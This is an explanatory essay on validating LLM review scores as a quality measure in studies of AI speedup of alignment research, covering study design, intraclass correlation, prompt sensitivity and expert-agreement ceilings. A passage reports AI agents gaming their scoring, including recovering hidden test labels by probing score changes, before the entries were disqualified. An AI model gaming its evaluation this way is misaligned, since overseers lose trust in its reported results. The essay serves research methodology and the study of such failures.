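# Validating LLM review scores as a measure of AI speedup in alignment research

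## What does a speedup study measure, and why use an automated review score?

Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems behave as their developers and users intend, including systems more capable than the people who oversee them. AI companies now use their own models for part of this research, and a speedup study is an attempt to measure how much faster the work goes as a result. A typical study has two groups, called arms, and compares research that people do with AI assistance in one arm to research that people do without it in the other. The people running the study record how long the work took in each arm and how good it was. Quality is harder to record than time. One cheap way to score it is to have a large language model (LLM) read and rate each output. The model is then called an LLM reviewer, and its rating is called a review score.

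Such studies are needed partly because AI also speeds up the research that makes models more capable. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose fourteen metrics for tracking how far AI has taken over AI research, and they want companies to track safety research separately from capabilities research. They argue that a general acceleration could do good or harm, and that harm could result if dangerous capabilities arrive before the safeguards. They also suggest that AI may speed up safety research less, because safety is harder to measure than capability, since a model may hide its misbehaviour, and people may struggle to accelerate what they can't measure. Companies could look for this gap by comparing AI performance on safety and capabilities tasks, surveying staff on different teams, or running randomized trials of people alone, AI alone and the two together.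 Chan and colleagues rate the trials as much more work than the other methods.

### How a speedup study works

Surveys are easy to run, but people can be badly wrong about their own speedup. The clearest evidence comes from a trial at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) found that software developers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, believed afterwards that it had cut it by 20%, and actually took 19% longer with it. The tools date from early 2025 and the slowdown is now out of date, but the trial's design is still the best one to copy.

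Sixteen experienced developers listed real issues (bug reports, feature requests) in open-source projects they knew well, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then assigned each of 246 issues to one condition or the other. The developers did the work and submitted it to the project, where another developer usually reviewed it. They made whatever changes the reviewer asked for and reported their hours before and after review. The effect is a ratio of average times:

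S = (expected time with AI allowed) / (expected time with AI disallowed) − 1

A value of −50% means that AI halves the time. Becker and colleagues estimated S by regression on the logarithm of time, using the forecasts to control for difficulty. Because the coin flip assigned issues, not developers, each developer could work in both arms. This keeps one unusually fast developer from skewing the comparison, which matters a lot with only sixteen people.

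Quality hardly appears in that formula, and the study's design made it reasonable to leave out. The developers defined their tasks before the coin flip, so AI could not change what counted as a task. Earlier field studies counted lines of code, commits or proposed code changes, all of which an AI tool can increase without getting more work done, by writing longer code or splitting one job into several. The projects also had strict reviewers, and the changes they accepted rarely contained mistakes. Because the standard of accepted work stayed roughly constant, the study could use time as its outcome.

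Research tasks have no such gate at the end. A researcher with an AI assistant can hand in a less thorough paper sooner, and a study that measures only time would count this as speedup. Suppose unassisted projects take 40 hours and experts rate them 6 out of 10 on average, while assisted projects take 25 hours and get a 5. On time alone, the speedup is 40/25, or 1.6. But if the unassisted researchers would also have reached a 5 after 25 hours, the AI has saved no time. Measuring only time can also hide a gain, because assisted researchers may use all 40 hours and produce something better. A study of research therefore needs to measure quality in both arms and convert any difference in quality into hours, which requires further assumptions.

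Time has also become harder to measure. In a February 2026 update, METR (2026) called the data from its newer experiment an unreliable signal of how much AI helps. More developers had declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI, which probably biases the estimated speedup downwards. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and it did not trust the hours recorded by developers who ran several AI agents at once. It still thought AI was probably speeding developers up more than before. One response is to give every participant the same number of hours and compare only what they produce. This solves some of the timekeeping problems but not the refusals, and it makes the study's result depend entirely on the quality measure.

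### Where a benchmark supplies the outcome

A study can measure quality by a verifiable outcome, expert grading or a review score. A verifiable outcome is one that a test or procedure can settle without anyone's opinion of the work, and where one exists, it is hard to justify using anything else. In the trial behind *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks that together model the reconstruction of a virus. Of those with LLMs, 5.2% completed the workflow, against 6.6% of those with only the internet, a difference well within chance. However, one of the people who ran the trial wrote for METR that it cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. The same writer warns that success is harder to define for novel research than for established protocols, and most alignment research is novel.

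Two 2026 studies from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, come closest to this standard in alignment research. They compare AI agents working alone with people working without them, and they don't use random assignment, so neither is a speedup study in the strict sense or yields a speedup factor. They do show how a benchmark can serve as the quality measure.

In the April study, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave nine Claude agents an open problem: train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision, as a stand-in for humans supervising AI that is smarter than they are. The outcome was "performance gap recovered":

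PGR = (trained strong model − weak teacher) / (strong model trained on correct labels − weak teacher)

where each term is performance on a test set. Zero means no improvement on the teacher, and 1 means that the weak supervision cost nothing. Two of the human authors spent seven days tuning four known methods and got to 0.23. The agents got to 0.97 within five days, at a cost of 800 agent-hours and about $18,000. Nobody had to form a view of the agents' prose to see which number was higher.

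Somebody still had to check how the agents got their scores. On a mathematics task, agents noticed that the most common answer was usually right and skipped the weak teacher. On a coding task, they ran the programs to see which ones worked. Some recovered hidden test labels by changing one prediction at a time and checking how the score changed. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the company's summary of the study, reports that the team detected and disqualified such entries. The best legitimate method scored 0.94 when the team applied it to mathematics and 0.47 on coding, but on Anthropic's production training system it gained only half a point, which is within the noise. Even an objective outcome therefore measured success on one dataset much better than it measured progress on the problem.

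The August study used a broader yardstick. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, set agents to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in small models, among them deception, jailbreaks and sycophancy (caving to a user's stated belief). For each benchmark they computed the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

closed fraction = (score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline)

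Chen and colleagues then took the geometric mean over the three to five benchmarks for that failure, so a method that left any one of them at baseline scored zero. They report scores for the winning methods from 26% for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking, which is exploiting a proxy for a goal instead of pursuing the goal. For seven of the ten failures, 28 researchers with at least a year in technical AI safety supplied 30 ideas, with up to eight hours for each. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Chen and colleagues rightly decline to treat this as a direct comparison. The humans could not revise their ideas after seeing a result, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 noisy scores.

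The study's appendix shows some of what the benchmarks leave out. Each method had to pass a check on general capability. All ten reported methods passed, although instruction-following fell under every one of them, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. The samples were so small that the check could only detect drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. Chen and colleagues add that their benchmarks are proxies for behaviour in real use, and that the results may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. A benchmark score also doesn't measure whether the write-up explains why a method works, or whether the problem was worth studying.

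Anthropic chose the April problem because it has a single objective measure, and acknowledges in its summary that alignment research often involves "fuzzier" problems. The fuzziest are in conceptual alignment work, which is safety research that advances by argument, where no experiment or proof settles the answer. Empirical safety research produces a trained model, an audit, or a measurement of a model's internals, which another team can rerun. A conceptual paper might examine whether a system trained to accept correction would have any reason to keep accepting it once it could foresee its own retraining. No leaderboard would show that the paper's answer was wrong, so readers have to judge whether the premises are plausible and whether the argument survives the obvious objections.

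Much research falls between these extremes. The LessWrong post *I underestimated safety research speedups from safe AI* lowers an earlier estimate after the writer moved from quick experiments on toy models to longer runs on real models with less clear metrics. The writer now guesses, without a measurement, that six to twelve months of better tools might give a speedup of 1.5 to 2 times. If the speedup generally shrinks with this kind of move, AI helps most where results are easiest to score, and a study confined to benchmark problems would overstate the speedup for alignment research as a whole.

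### Expert grading and the LLM reviewer

Experts can grade work that has no benchmark. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a study produces 100 papers and three experts each spend three hours on every paper. At $150 an hour, the rate Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers, those 900 hours would cost $135,000. Expert time may be a tighter constraint than money, since few people can judge a subtle alignment argument and grading takes time from their own research. Experts also disagree, so one grade per paper is noisy. They may also recognise AI-assisted prose and grade it higher or lower as a result.

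*RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 16 people experienced in human uplift studies, which measure how access to AI changes human performance, most often in biology. The interviewees worried about whether the tasks resemble the real activity, and about how much a study has to narrow its subject to be feasible. One pointed out that finding no uplift on one pathway does not rule it out on others. They recommended using several performance measures instead of one, and scoring sub-tasks separately to capture partial progress. They also noted that participants cannot be blind to whether they are using AI, but the people who assess the results can be, which partly helps.

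A single overall grade for a research paper fits that advice poorly, whether a person or an LLM gives it. Separate ratings for, say, soundness and importance would fit it better. The advice on blinding is easy to follow in the sense that graders don't need to be told which arm a paper came from, but they may be able to infer it from the text.

An LLM reviewer removes most of the cost. The agents in the August study, which searched the literature and wrote training code, used roughly $4 of model time an hour, and one reading of a paper should not cost more than that. A study could score every output several times on the day it came in, with identical instructions for both arms. But until someone shows that review scores correlate with expert judgment, they could be measuring length or polish, and AI assistance adds plenty of both. Participants who know that a model will grade them can also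 tailor their writing to it. The agents in the April study attacked their scoring system in ways the researchers had not predicted, even though that system used correct labels.

A limited search found no published alignment speedup study that used a review score as its outcome. The closest is a side experiment by Chen and colleagues, in which an agent could pursue a method only if an LLM judge rated it sufficiently novel. The novelty rating of the winning method rose from 39 to 64 for sycophancy and from 42 to 66 for power seeking. In an open-ended audit of the trained models' behaviour, the more novel method did much better on power seeking but worse on sycophancy. A higher rating therefore did not reliably come with a better result, although this is only two cases and the judge rated novelty rather than quality.

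### What a comparison asks of the score

Reliability is the agreement of a measure with itself. If an LLM reviewer gives the same paper 7, 7 and 6 on three runs, its run-to-run reliability looks good; if it gives 8, 4 and 6, it does not. (These figures and all those below are invented, on a ten-point scale.)

Validity is the degree to which the score measures what it is supposed to measure, here research quality as experts judge it. A reviewer that gives 7 to every paper with a long bibliography and 5 to all others is perfectly reliable but has almost no validity. Paskov and colleagues use the term construct validity for the fit between a measure and the abstract concept it represents.

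Differential bias is an error that is larger on average in one arm than in the other. Suppose experts would rate the papers in both arms 6 on average, but the LLM reviewer gives the unassisted papers a 6 and the assisted ones a 7 because their prose is smoother. The study would then show a one-point gain from AI when there was no gain.

A speedup study is more exposed to differential bias than to most other faults. Treat each review score as the expert rating plus an error. Then

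difference in average score = difference in average expert rating + (average error, assisted − average error, unassisted)

Any error common to both arms cancels when they are compared. A reviewer that scores every paper two points below the experts is a poor judge of a single paper, but this error doesn't affect the comparison. Suppose instead that a reviewer scores every assisted paper 0.3 points above the experts and every unassisted paper 0.3 points below. If the two arms are equally good and expert ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5, its scores correlate with the experts' at about 0.98, so it grades single papers very well. But it adds 0.6 points to the measured difference between the arms, an error that could easily exceed the real effect. A larger study would not help, because this error, unlike random error, does not average out over more papers.

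Even strong evidence that a model grades papers well is not enough to justify using it in a speedup study. The people running the study also need to know the average error of its scores in each arm. To estimate this, they need held-out expert ratings of papers from both arms, meaning ratings that were not used to build, prompt or tune the model.

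## How repeatable is the score, and how much does averaging help?

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it can give the same paper a 6 on one run and a 7 on the next. The wording of the prompt and the choice of model also affect the score. Anyone running a speedup study needs to know the size of each effect, because the remedies differ. Averaging several reviews of each paper reduces the random variation between runs. But if a model overrates papers with long bibliographies, it does so in every run, and averaging its scores doesn't reduce that error.

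### The intraclass correlation

The usual measure of run-to-run reliability is the intraclass correlation, or ICC. It is the share of the variance in scores that comes from differences between papers:

ICC = (variance between papers) / (variance between papers + variance between runs on the same paper)

Suppose a reviewer scores three papers twice, giving the first 8 and 6, the second 4 and 6, and the third 4 and 2. Each paper's two scores have a variance of 2, so the run variance is 2. The papers' averages are 7, 5 and 3, which have a variance of 4. Noise between runs accounts for 1 of that 4, because averaging two scores halves the run variance. The remaining 3 is the variance between papers, so the ICC is 3/(3 + 2) = 0.6.

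Real values can be about this low. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two small OpenAI models scored answers to 29 questions 50 times each. The ICC was 0.58 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.77 for GPT-4.1-mini, so noise made up 42% and 23% of the variance in a single score, respectively. With that much noise, a single score of 8 for one answer and 9 for another is poor evidence that the first answer is worse.

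An ICC also depends on which papers are in the sample. If the three papers above had been closer in quality, with a variance of 1 instead of 3, the same reviewer with the same noise would have had an ICC of 0.33. A reviewer will therefore look more reliable on a mix of excellent and very weak conference submissions than on papers from a speedup study, where the participants probably have similar training and the same brief.

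Noise matters more when a study is looking for a small difference. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, used GPT-4o mini to score 200 examples per task ten times. The 95% confidence intervals for the average scores were 0.009 to 0.021 wide. That is narrow compared with the full range of scores across the models tested, but about as wide as the typical gap between neighbours in the ranking. The average scores of the two arms of a speedup study may be just as close together.

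### Separating runs, prompts and models

Running one model with one prompt many times measures run noise and nothing else. To measure the other sources, a study needs a crossed design, in which every model reviews every paper under every prompt, several times each. The analysis then treats each score as a sum:

score = overall average + paper + model + prompt + (model × prompt) + (paper × model) + (paper × prompt) + (paper × model × prompt) + run noise

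The model, prompt and model × prompt terms shift every paper's score by the same amount. For example, a strict prompt might lower every score by one point. The terms that combine a paper with a model or a prompt are errors that vary by paper, such as one model scoring papers with long bibliographies too high. Each term has its own variance, called a variance component.

Analysis of variance estimates these components by comparing averages. The spread of the runs within one combination of paper, model and prompt gives the run noise. The paper × prompt component measures how much the gap between two prompts varies from paper to paper. It is zero if one prompt is always a point stricter, and large if that prompt is two points stricter on some papers and no stricter on others. As in the three-paper example, the analyst has to subtract the variation that run noise alone would produce. The paper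 component is the remaining difference between papers, which persists when the run, the prompt and the model all change.

Statisticians call this approach generalisability theory. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) applies it to LLM ratings, with models and prompts as the crossed factors, and defines two summary coefficients. Relative reliability counts only errors that change how the rated items compare with one another. Absolute reliability also counts the uniform shifts.

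The ICC comes in the same two versions. *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2025) gives the formulas for a table in which k raters have each scored n items:

consistency: ICC(C,1) = (MSR − MSE) / (MSR + (k − 1)MSE)

absolute agreement: ICC(A,1) = (MSR − MSE) / (MSR + (k − 1)MSE + k(MSC − MSE)/n)

MSR is the mean square for the items, MSC the mean square for the raters, and MSE the residual mean square. For repeatability, the "raters" can be prompts. Suppose three papers score 7, 5 and 3 under one prompt and 6, 4 and 2 under another (invented numbers again). The consistency is 1, because the differences between the papers' scores are the same under both prompts. The absolute agreement is 0.89, because every paper scores one point lower under the second prompt.

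When a speedup study scores both arms with the same models and prompts, a uniform shift in scores cancels because it affects both arms equally. The shift no longer cancels if the provider updates the model halfway through the study and most of the assisted papers arrive after the update, so the study then needs absolute agreement.

Changing the prompt can shift scores by more than any plausible effect of AI assistance. In *When Your Reviewer is an LLM*, Zhu, Xiong and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5-mini rate conference papers under different instructions. The model gave 66% of papers an 8 when it had no reference papers to calibrate against, but gave 7% an 8 and 73% a 6 when told to be a tough evaluator. The average works out to about 7.3 in the first case and 5.8 in the second. Because the tough prompt gave so many papers the same score, it also left little room to tell them apart.

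Evidence on how much prompts matter is mixed. *Knowledge without Wisdom* reports that prompts accounted for little variance compared with other sources, even when their interaction with the model was included. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) recommends checking that a judge is consistent across prompt variants before comparing it with humans. This order is sensible because the consistency check needs no expert time.

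A study can also report a reliability statistic that contains no information about the reviewer. Suppose an LLM reviewer answers ten yes-or-no questions about each paper, and the study reports KR-20, a standard measure of how consistent the answers to a test's questions are with one another. A reviewer that answered all ten questions according to the paper's length would have an excellent KR-20. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) explains that with one judge and one prompt, nothing on the judge's side varies. The judge's errors merge with the differences between papers and between questions, and no statistic computed from those differences can isolate the errors.

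A crossed design has a milder form of the same problem. Its paper component includes real differences in quality, but also any error that every model makes under every prompt. If all current models overrate polished prose, the design will count the effect of polish as a difference between papers. *The Coin Flip Judge?* and *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* are therefore wrong to describe the reproducible share of the variance as "true" or "genuine" quality. Only a comparison with experts can show how much of that share is quality.

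### Repeatability on real submissions

*Review Arcade* (Hatzel, Steindl and Strich, 2026) used something close to a crossed design on real papers. It tested six models and five prompts on 984 submissions to ACL Rolling Review, the shared reviewing system of the main computational linguistics conferences. Conferences had rejected roughly a third of these papers. Reviewers in that system give an overall score from 1 to 5 in half-point steps. The prompts ranged from a one-line request for a review to a long description of a strict senior reviewer. The four models with downloadable weights reviewed every paper three times per prompt, while GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini reviewed every paper once per prompt. The models were given the text and tables of each paper, but only the captions of its figures.

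Averaged over all combinations of model and prompt, the three runs did not all give the same overall score for 40.5% of papers, and the scores were more than half a point apart for 22.1%. Llama-3.3-70B's score changed between runs on 8.8% of papers under a prompt based on the conference's guidelines, while Qwen3.6-35B's changed on 84.7% under the one-line prompt.

These percentages are hard to interpret, partly because the prompts use different scales. One prompt requires a whole number, so any change is at least a full point. Under this prompt, Qwen's score changed on 60.8% of papers. Under a prompt that allows half points, its score changed on 79.1% of papers, but by more than half a point on only 20.1%. It isn't obvious which prompt makes Qwen a more reliable reviewer.

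A score that rarely changes can also be useless, since a model that gave every paper a 3 would never change its scores. Llama changed its scores least often and had the lowest correlation with human reviewers of the five models in that comparison (0.10, averaged over prompts), while Qwen changed its scores most often and had the highest (0.19). An ICC would be more informative here than the percentage of changed scores because it compares the noise between runs with the spread between papers.

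Individual scores varied a lot between runs, but the results for the whole collection barely changed. Repeating a run changed the correlation with human reviewers, and the average distance from their scores, by only about 0.02. As a baseline for their experiment on revising papers, Hatzel and colleagues also had Qwen score the same unedited papers ten times. Between the first and last scores, 28% of papers went down, 27% went up, and the average did not detectably change. This is reassuring for a speedup study, which compares averages over many papers and can tolerate a lot of noise in each paper's score.

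Changing the prompt did much more damage. It moved the average distance from human scores by up to about a quarter of a point, and it moved the correlations too:

| Model | Correlation with human reviews, average over five prompts | Correlation under the model's best prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 0.19 | 0.22 |
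| Gemma-3-27B | 0.15 | 0.21 |

Human reviewers' scores for the same paper correlated at 0.31, so the best setting looks nearly as good as a second human. There are two reasons to discount this result. Hatzel and colleagues chose each model's best prompt using the same papers they measured it on, and the best of five noisy results tends to look better than it is. They also compared each LLM score with whichever human review was closest to it, which favors the LLM wherever a paper had more than one review. No single prompt was best for every model, or even for one model on both accepted and rejected papers, so nobody could have known in advance which to use. The one-line prompt did surprisingly well.

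The models did even worse on absolute accuracy. The best model was 0.70 points away from the average human score, while always answering 2.5 would have been 0.64 away. Some of that error may come from scoring everything too high or too low by the same amount, which matters less when the study compares two arms.

Hatzel and colleagues conclude that LLM reviews are too unstable from run to run to be reliable, but in a speedup study this instability is less worrying than sensitivity to the prompt. Run noise is the easiest problem to fix, and it largely averages out over hundreds of papers anyway. A study that uses only one prompt could not detect prompt sensitivity from its own data.

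### Committees of models

A second experiment, on papers from two large machine-learning conferences, came out much more favourably. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *APRES*, wanted to know whether LLM reviewers are more consistent than human committees. They used four models: o1 and o3 from OpenAI, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash from Google. Each model compared papers two at a time, with reviews of both papers in its prompt, and chose the better one. Up to 20,000 such comparisons went into a rating for each paper, under a system that chess organisations use to rank players. The top 25% of papers counted as accepted. Zhao and colleagues then computed a disagreement rate for each pair of models, and for two runs of the same model:

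disagreement rate = (papers that one committee accepts and the other rejects) / (all papers)

Human committees disagreed on 23% of papers in the 2021 consistency experiment at NeurIPS, one of the two conferences. Many pairs of models disagreed less often than this. Models from the same family agreed most. For example, o1 mostly agreed with o3, and the two Gemini models mostly agreed with each other. But some pairs from different families disagreed more often than a random baseline.

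Two committees that each accepted a random quarter of the papers would disagree on 2 × 0.25 × 0.75 = 37.5% of them. If two models that each accept a quarter disagree on more than that, they have fewer accepted papers in common than chance would produce. Such models cannot both be tracking quality well, even if each is highly repeatable.

The design also makes the scores look more repeatable than single reviews would be. The test set has about 2,700 papers, so with 20,000 comparisons each paper appears in roughly 15. The final rating combines all of them, which makes it closer to an average of many reviews than to a single score. Accept-or-reject decisions also hide any changes in ranking within the accepted quarter. Zhao and colleagues treat the consistency as evidence that their system gives a reliable signal of quality. Their finding that higher ratings go with more favourable conference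 decisions is better evidence, and a model's agreement with itself, or with a closely related model from the same company, adds very little to it.

### What averaging removes

The effect of averaging follows from a short calculation. For one model and one prompt, write each score as

score = quality + persistent error + run noise

and leave out uniform shifts, which don't affect correlations. Assume that the three parts are unrelated to one another, and call their variances Q, P and N. Now average k runs on the same paper. Quality and persistent error are identical in every run, so they pass through the average unchanged. The noise is independent from run to run, so its variance falls to N/k. Therefore

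variance of the average score = Q + P + N/k

The correlation between the average score and true quality is their covariance divided by the product of their standard deviations. The covariance is just Q, because neither the persistent error nor the noise has anything to do with quality. This gives

correlation with quality = √( Q / (Q + P + N/k) )

As an invented example, suppose that quality accounts for 0.40 of the variance of a single score, persistent error for 0.35 and run noise for 0.25. Repeatability here means the expected correlation between the average of k runs and the average of another k runs. For a single run, this is the intraclass correlation (ICC).

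| Runs averaged | Repeatability | Correlation with true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| 5 | 0.94 | 0.71 |
| 20 | 0.98 | 0.72 |
| no limit | 1.00 | 0.73 |

Averaging five runs captures most of the available benefit. The AI Scientist, a system that automates machine-learning research, also combines five reviews into one score. With more runs, repeatability keeps rising towards 1, but the correlation with quality cannot exceed √(0.40/0.75) = 0.73. A study that reported only repeatability (the middle column) would therefore make its score look much better than it was.

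The middle column follows a formula that psychologists have used for over a century to work out how much more reliable a test becomes when they lengthen it. If r is the ICC of a single run, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the repeatability of an average of k runs as

repeatability = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

In the model above, the repeatable part of the average score has variance Q + P, so its share of the total variance is (Q + P)/(Q + P + N/k). If we scale the total variance of one score to 1, Q + P equals r and N equals 1 − r, which gives the Spearman–Brown formula. For the two judges in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, averaging five runs should raise the ICC from 0.58 to 0.87 for one and from 0.77 to 0.94 for the other.

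Q and P enter the formula only as a sum, so repeated scores alone cannot separate quality from persistent error. One reviewer might have shares of 0.70 for quality and 0.05 for persistent error, and another might have 0.05 and 0.70. Both have an ICC of 0.75 on a single run and 0.94 on five, but the five-run average correlates with true quality at 0.94 for the first reviewer and 0.25 for the second.

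The Spearman–Brown formula implies a limit on how much averaging can help. The score's correlation with quality grows in proportion to the square root of its repeatability, so averaging can multiply that correlation by at most 1/√r, where r is the repeatability of a single run. The maximum gain is 15% with an ICC of 0.75 and about 32% with the weaker judge's ICC of 0.58. Researchers can measure r on their own study's papers in an afternoon and then decide whether more runs are worth paying for.

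For a comparison between arms, averaging several runs per paper usually helps less than collecting more papers. With 50 papers in each arm, the shares above, and scores with a standard deviation of 1 point, the standard error of the difference between the arms is √(2 × 1/50) = 0.20 points with one run per paper, 0.18 with five, and 0.17 with unlimited runs. Five runs per paper reduce the standard error about as much as having 25% more papers with one run each. The extra runs are still worthwhile, since a review costs far less than a research project. Neither more runs nor more papers will remove differential bias.

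### When a panel of different models helps

Whether an error persists after averaging depends on what the study averages over. An error specific to one prompt remains when the study averages repeated runs, but shrinks when it averages over prompts. Repeated runs also can't reduce an error specific to one model, but averaging over different models can, provided that they make different mistakes.

Suppose m models each review a paper once. Their persistent errors have the same variance P, and any two of them have a correlation of c. Then

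variance of the panel's average = Q + P(c + (1 − c)/m) + N/m

Adding more models to the panel does not reduce cP, the part of the error that the models share. With the same invented shares as before, averaging three runs of a single model gives a correlation with true quality of 0.69. A panel of three models with uncorrelated errors would reach 0.82. If the models' errors correlate at 0.5, the panel reaches 0.75. If they correlate at 0.9, it reaches 0.70, which is hardly better than running one model three times.

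The models also need to be of roughly similar quality, because averaging in a much worse one gives a larger error than using the better one alone. If their errors are uncorrelated, the worse model's error variance can be up to three times the better one's before averaging does harm, but this limit falls to about 1.7 times if the errors have a correlation of 0.5. Adding the weakest model in *Review Arcade* to the strongest for the sake of diversity might easily make the score worse.

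Nobody seems to have measured c for research papers, which would require expert ratings of the same papers. The closest evidence is about reviewers' written criticisms, not their scores. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, collected reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro each reviewed the papers as agents with access to the supplementary files and code. The team split all reviews into individual criticisms and counted how often two reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of the paper. A language model matched the criticisms, and the team corrected its counts using a small set of hand-labelled pairs.

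Kim and colleagues paired each criticism from one reviewer with each criticism from another, and found that 20.9% of the pairs matched for two AI reviewers and 3.4% for two human reviewers. The length of the reviews probably explains part of the difference. The AI reviewers could make at most five criticisms and averaged about four, while the humans averaged nearly nine. If two reviewers have two criticisms in common, they match on 2 of 16 pairs (12.5%) when each lists four criticisms, but on 2 of 81 (2.5%) when each lists nine.

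The figures for coverage are less sensitive to length and still show redundancy. One AI reviewer made 26.9% of the criticisms that a human reviewer had made, and the three together made 46.3%. If their findings had been independent, the three would have covered about 61%. Even reviewers who worked separately would likely fall somewhat short of that, because some flaws are easier for everyone to spot than others. Of the 260 comments on weaknesses from the scientists who evaluated the reviews, 28 were about redundancy among the three AI reviewers. It was the fourth most common complaint, after ignorance of a field's norms, excessive harshness, and claims that something was missing when the paper contained it.

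AI reviewers may agree because they have found the same real flaws, rather than because they share an error. Experts judged between 82% and 86% of each model's criticisms to be correct. Kim and colleagues ran each model only once per paper, so their data cannot show whether two different models overlap any less than two runs of the same one. Their study still casts doubt on the assumption that three models from three companies give three independent opinions. *APRES* points the other way, since it found that some models from different companies barely agreed, but it tested older models and compared rankings instead of criticisms. Given both results, c could be almost anywhere between 0 and 1, so a speedup study that relies on a panel will have to estimate it.

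### What a study should report

A speedup study should report the version of each model, the full prompt, the rating scale, the sampling settings, and the number of runs per paper. It should score all the papers in one batch, with the two arms mixed together, so that a change to the model cannot affect mainly one arm. It should fix the prompt before scoring begins. If the researchers choose the prompt by comparing several against expert ratings, they need new expert ratings to test it.

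The main measure of repeatability should be an ICC with a confidence interval, calculated on the study's own papers. An ICC from conference submissions is not a substitute, because the ICC depends on the spread of quality in the sample. The study should also report the ICC separately for each arm. If AI assistance makes papers more alike in quality, the same run noise will produce a lower ICC in the assisted arm. Readers also need the distribution of scores, which would reveal a reviewer that gives almost everything a 6.

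Estimating the variance components for prompts and models requires a crossed design, but a subset of the papers is enough. Thirty papers, three models and three prompts, with three runs of each combination, make 810 reviews. At $4 a review, a high estimate, this would cost $3,240. With only three models and three prompts, the estimates for those components will be rough, and the researchers should report that.

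The most useful result to report is the difference between the arms under every combination of model and prompt. Large prompt effects are harmless if the assisted papers score about 0.4 points higher under every prompt. If they score 0.5 points higher under one reasonable prompt and 0.2 points lower under another (invented figures), the result depends on a more or less arbitrary choice of prompt, and averaging over the two prompts would hide this.

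## How well do LLM scores match expert judgments of machine-learning papers?

Most tests of LLM reviewers compare their scores with those of human reviewers at machine-learning conferences, because some of these conferences publish their reviews. The human reviewers often disagree with each other, so no LLM reviewer can agree perfectly with all of them. The baseline for a fair test is therefore how well one group of experts predicts the judgments of another.

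### How much experts agree with each other

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, has twice tested how consistently it accepts papers by sending about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports that in 2014 the committees accepted 43 and 44 of 166 papers but had only 22 in common. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes a repeat with 882 papers in 2021. Each committee had its own reviewers and area chair, who oversees the reviews and recommends a decision. The organisers did not tell either committee that another had the same paper. Of the papers that one committee accepted, the other rejected 50.6%. If both committees had accepted papers at random, at the same rate, the figure would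 have been 77%.

Some of these disagreements were over borderline papers. The committees disagreed on 23% of papers, but on only 16% if a decision that the area chair marked as borderline counts as agreeing with either outcome. They agreed least about which papers were best. One committee recommended 29 papers for a talk or a spotlight, the other recommended 25, and only three papers were on both lists.

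Cortes and Lawrence traced the disagreement to its sources by splitting each reviewer's score into three parts:

score = quality that all reviewers see + the reviewer's general leniency + the reviewer's own opinion of this paper

The variances of the parts were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27, so even after a correction for leniency, half of the variance in a reviewer's scores came from opinion that other reviewers didn't share.

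Experts can agree with one another and still be wrong. Among the 414 accepted papers from 2014 that Cortes and Lawrence traced, review scores had almost no correlation with later citations (0.05), though there was some correlation among rejected papers. Accepted papers cover a narrow range of scores, which lowers any correlation, and citations partly measure popularity. Still, expert ratings are only a proxy for research quality, and comparing LLM scores with them can't reveal anything that the experts miss.

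### The noise ceiling

Disagreement among experts limits the correlation that any LLM reviewer can reach, and the limit is easy to derive. Let M be the average rating that a panel gives a paper, and T the average that an unlimited number of similar experts would give it. Then M = T + E, where E is the panel's error. The reliability of the panel's average is the share of its variance that comes from T:

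R = variance of T / variance of M

Let X be the review score. If the LLM reviewer has no access to the panel's reviews, X should be unrelated to E, so the covariance of X with M is the same as its covariance with T. Dividing by the standard deviations gives

correlation of X with M = (correlation of X with T) × √R

The correlation of X with T is at most 1, so the correlation of X with the panel's average is at most √R, which is called the noise ceiling.

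If two committees make independent errors, the correlation between their average scores is a direct estimate of R. At NeurIPS in 2021, this correlation was 0.575 before discussion, so the ceiling was √0.575, or 0.76. Even LLM scores that matched the expert consensus exactly on every paper would have correlated with a committee's average at only 0.76.

When a paper has only one panel, researchers can estimate R from the spread of its members' ratings. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) does this for 8,655 submissions to ICLR 2025, another large machine-learning conference. Reliability was 0.327 for one reviewer and 0.663 for the average of about four, which gives a ceiling of about 0.81. On a test set chosen to cover nearly the whole range from terrible to excellent, the ceiling rose to 0.95. A raw correlation of 0.7 would therefore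 be about 86% of the ceiling on the first set but only 74% on the second.

A speedup study will probably have a lower ceiling than either, because its papers will be more alike. If experts disagree as much as they did at ICLR but the standard deviation of paper quality is half as large, the average of four experts' scores has a reliability of 0.33, and the ceiling falls to 0.57.

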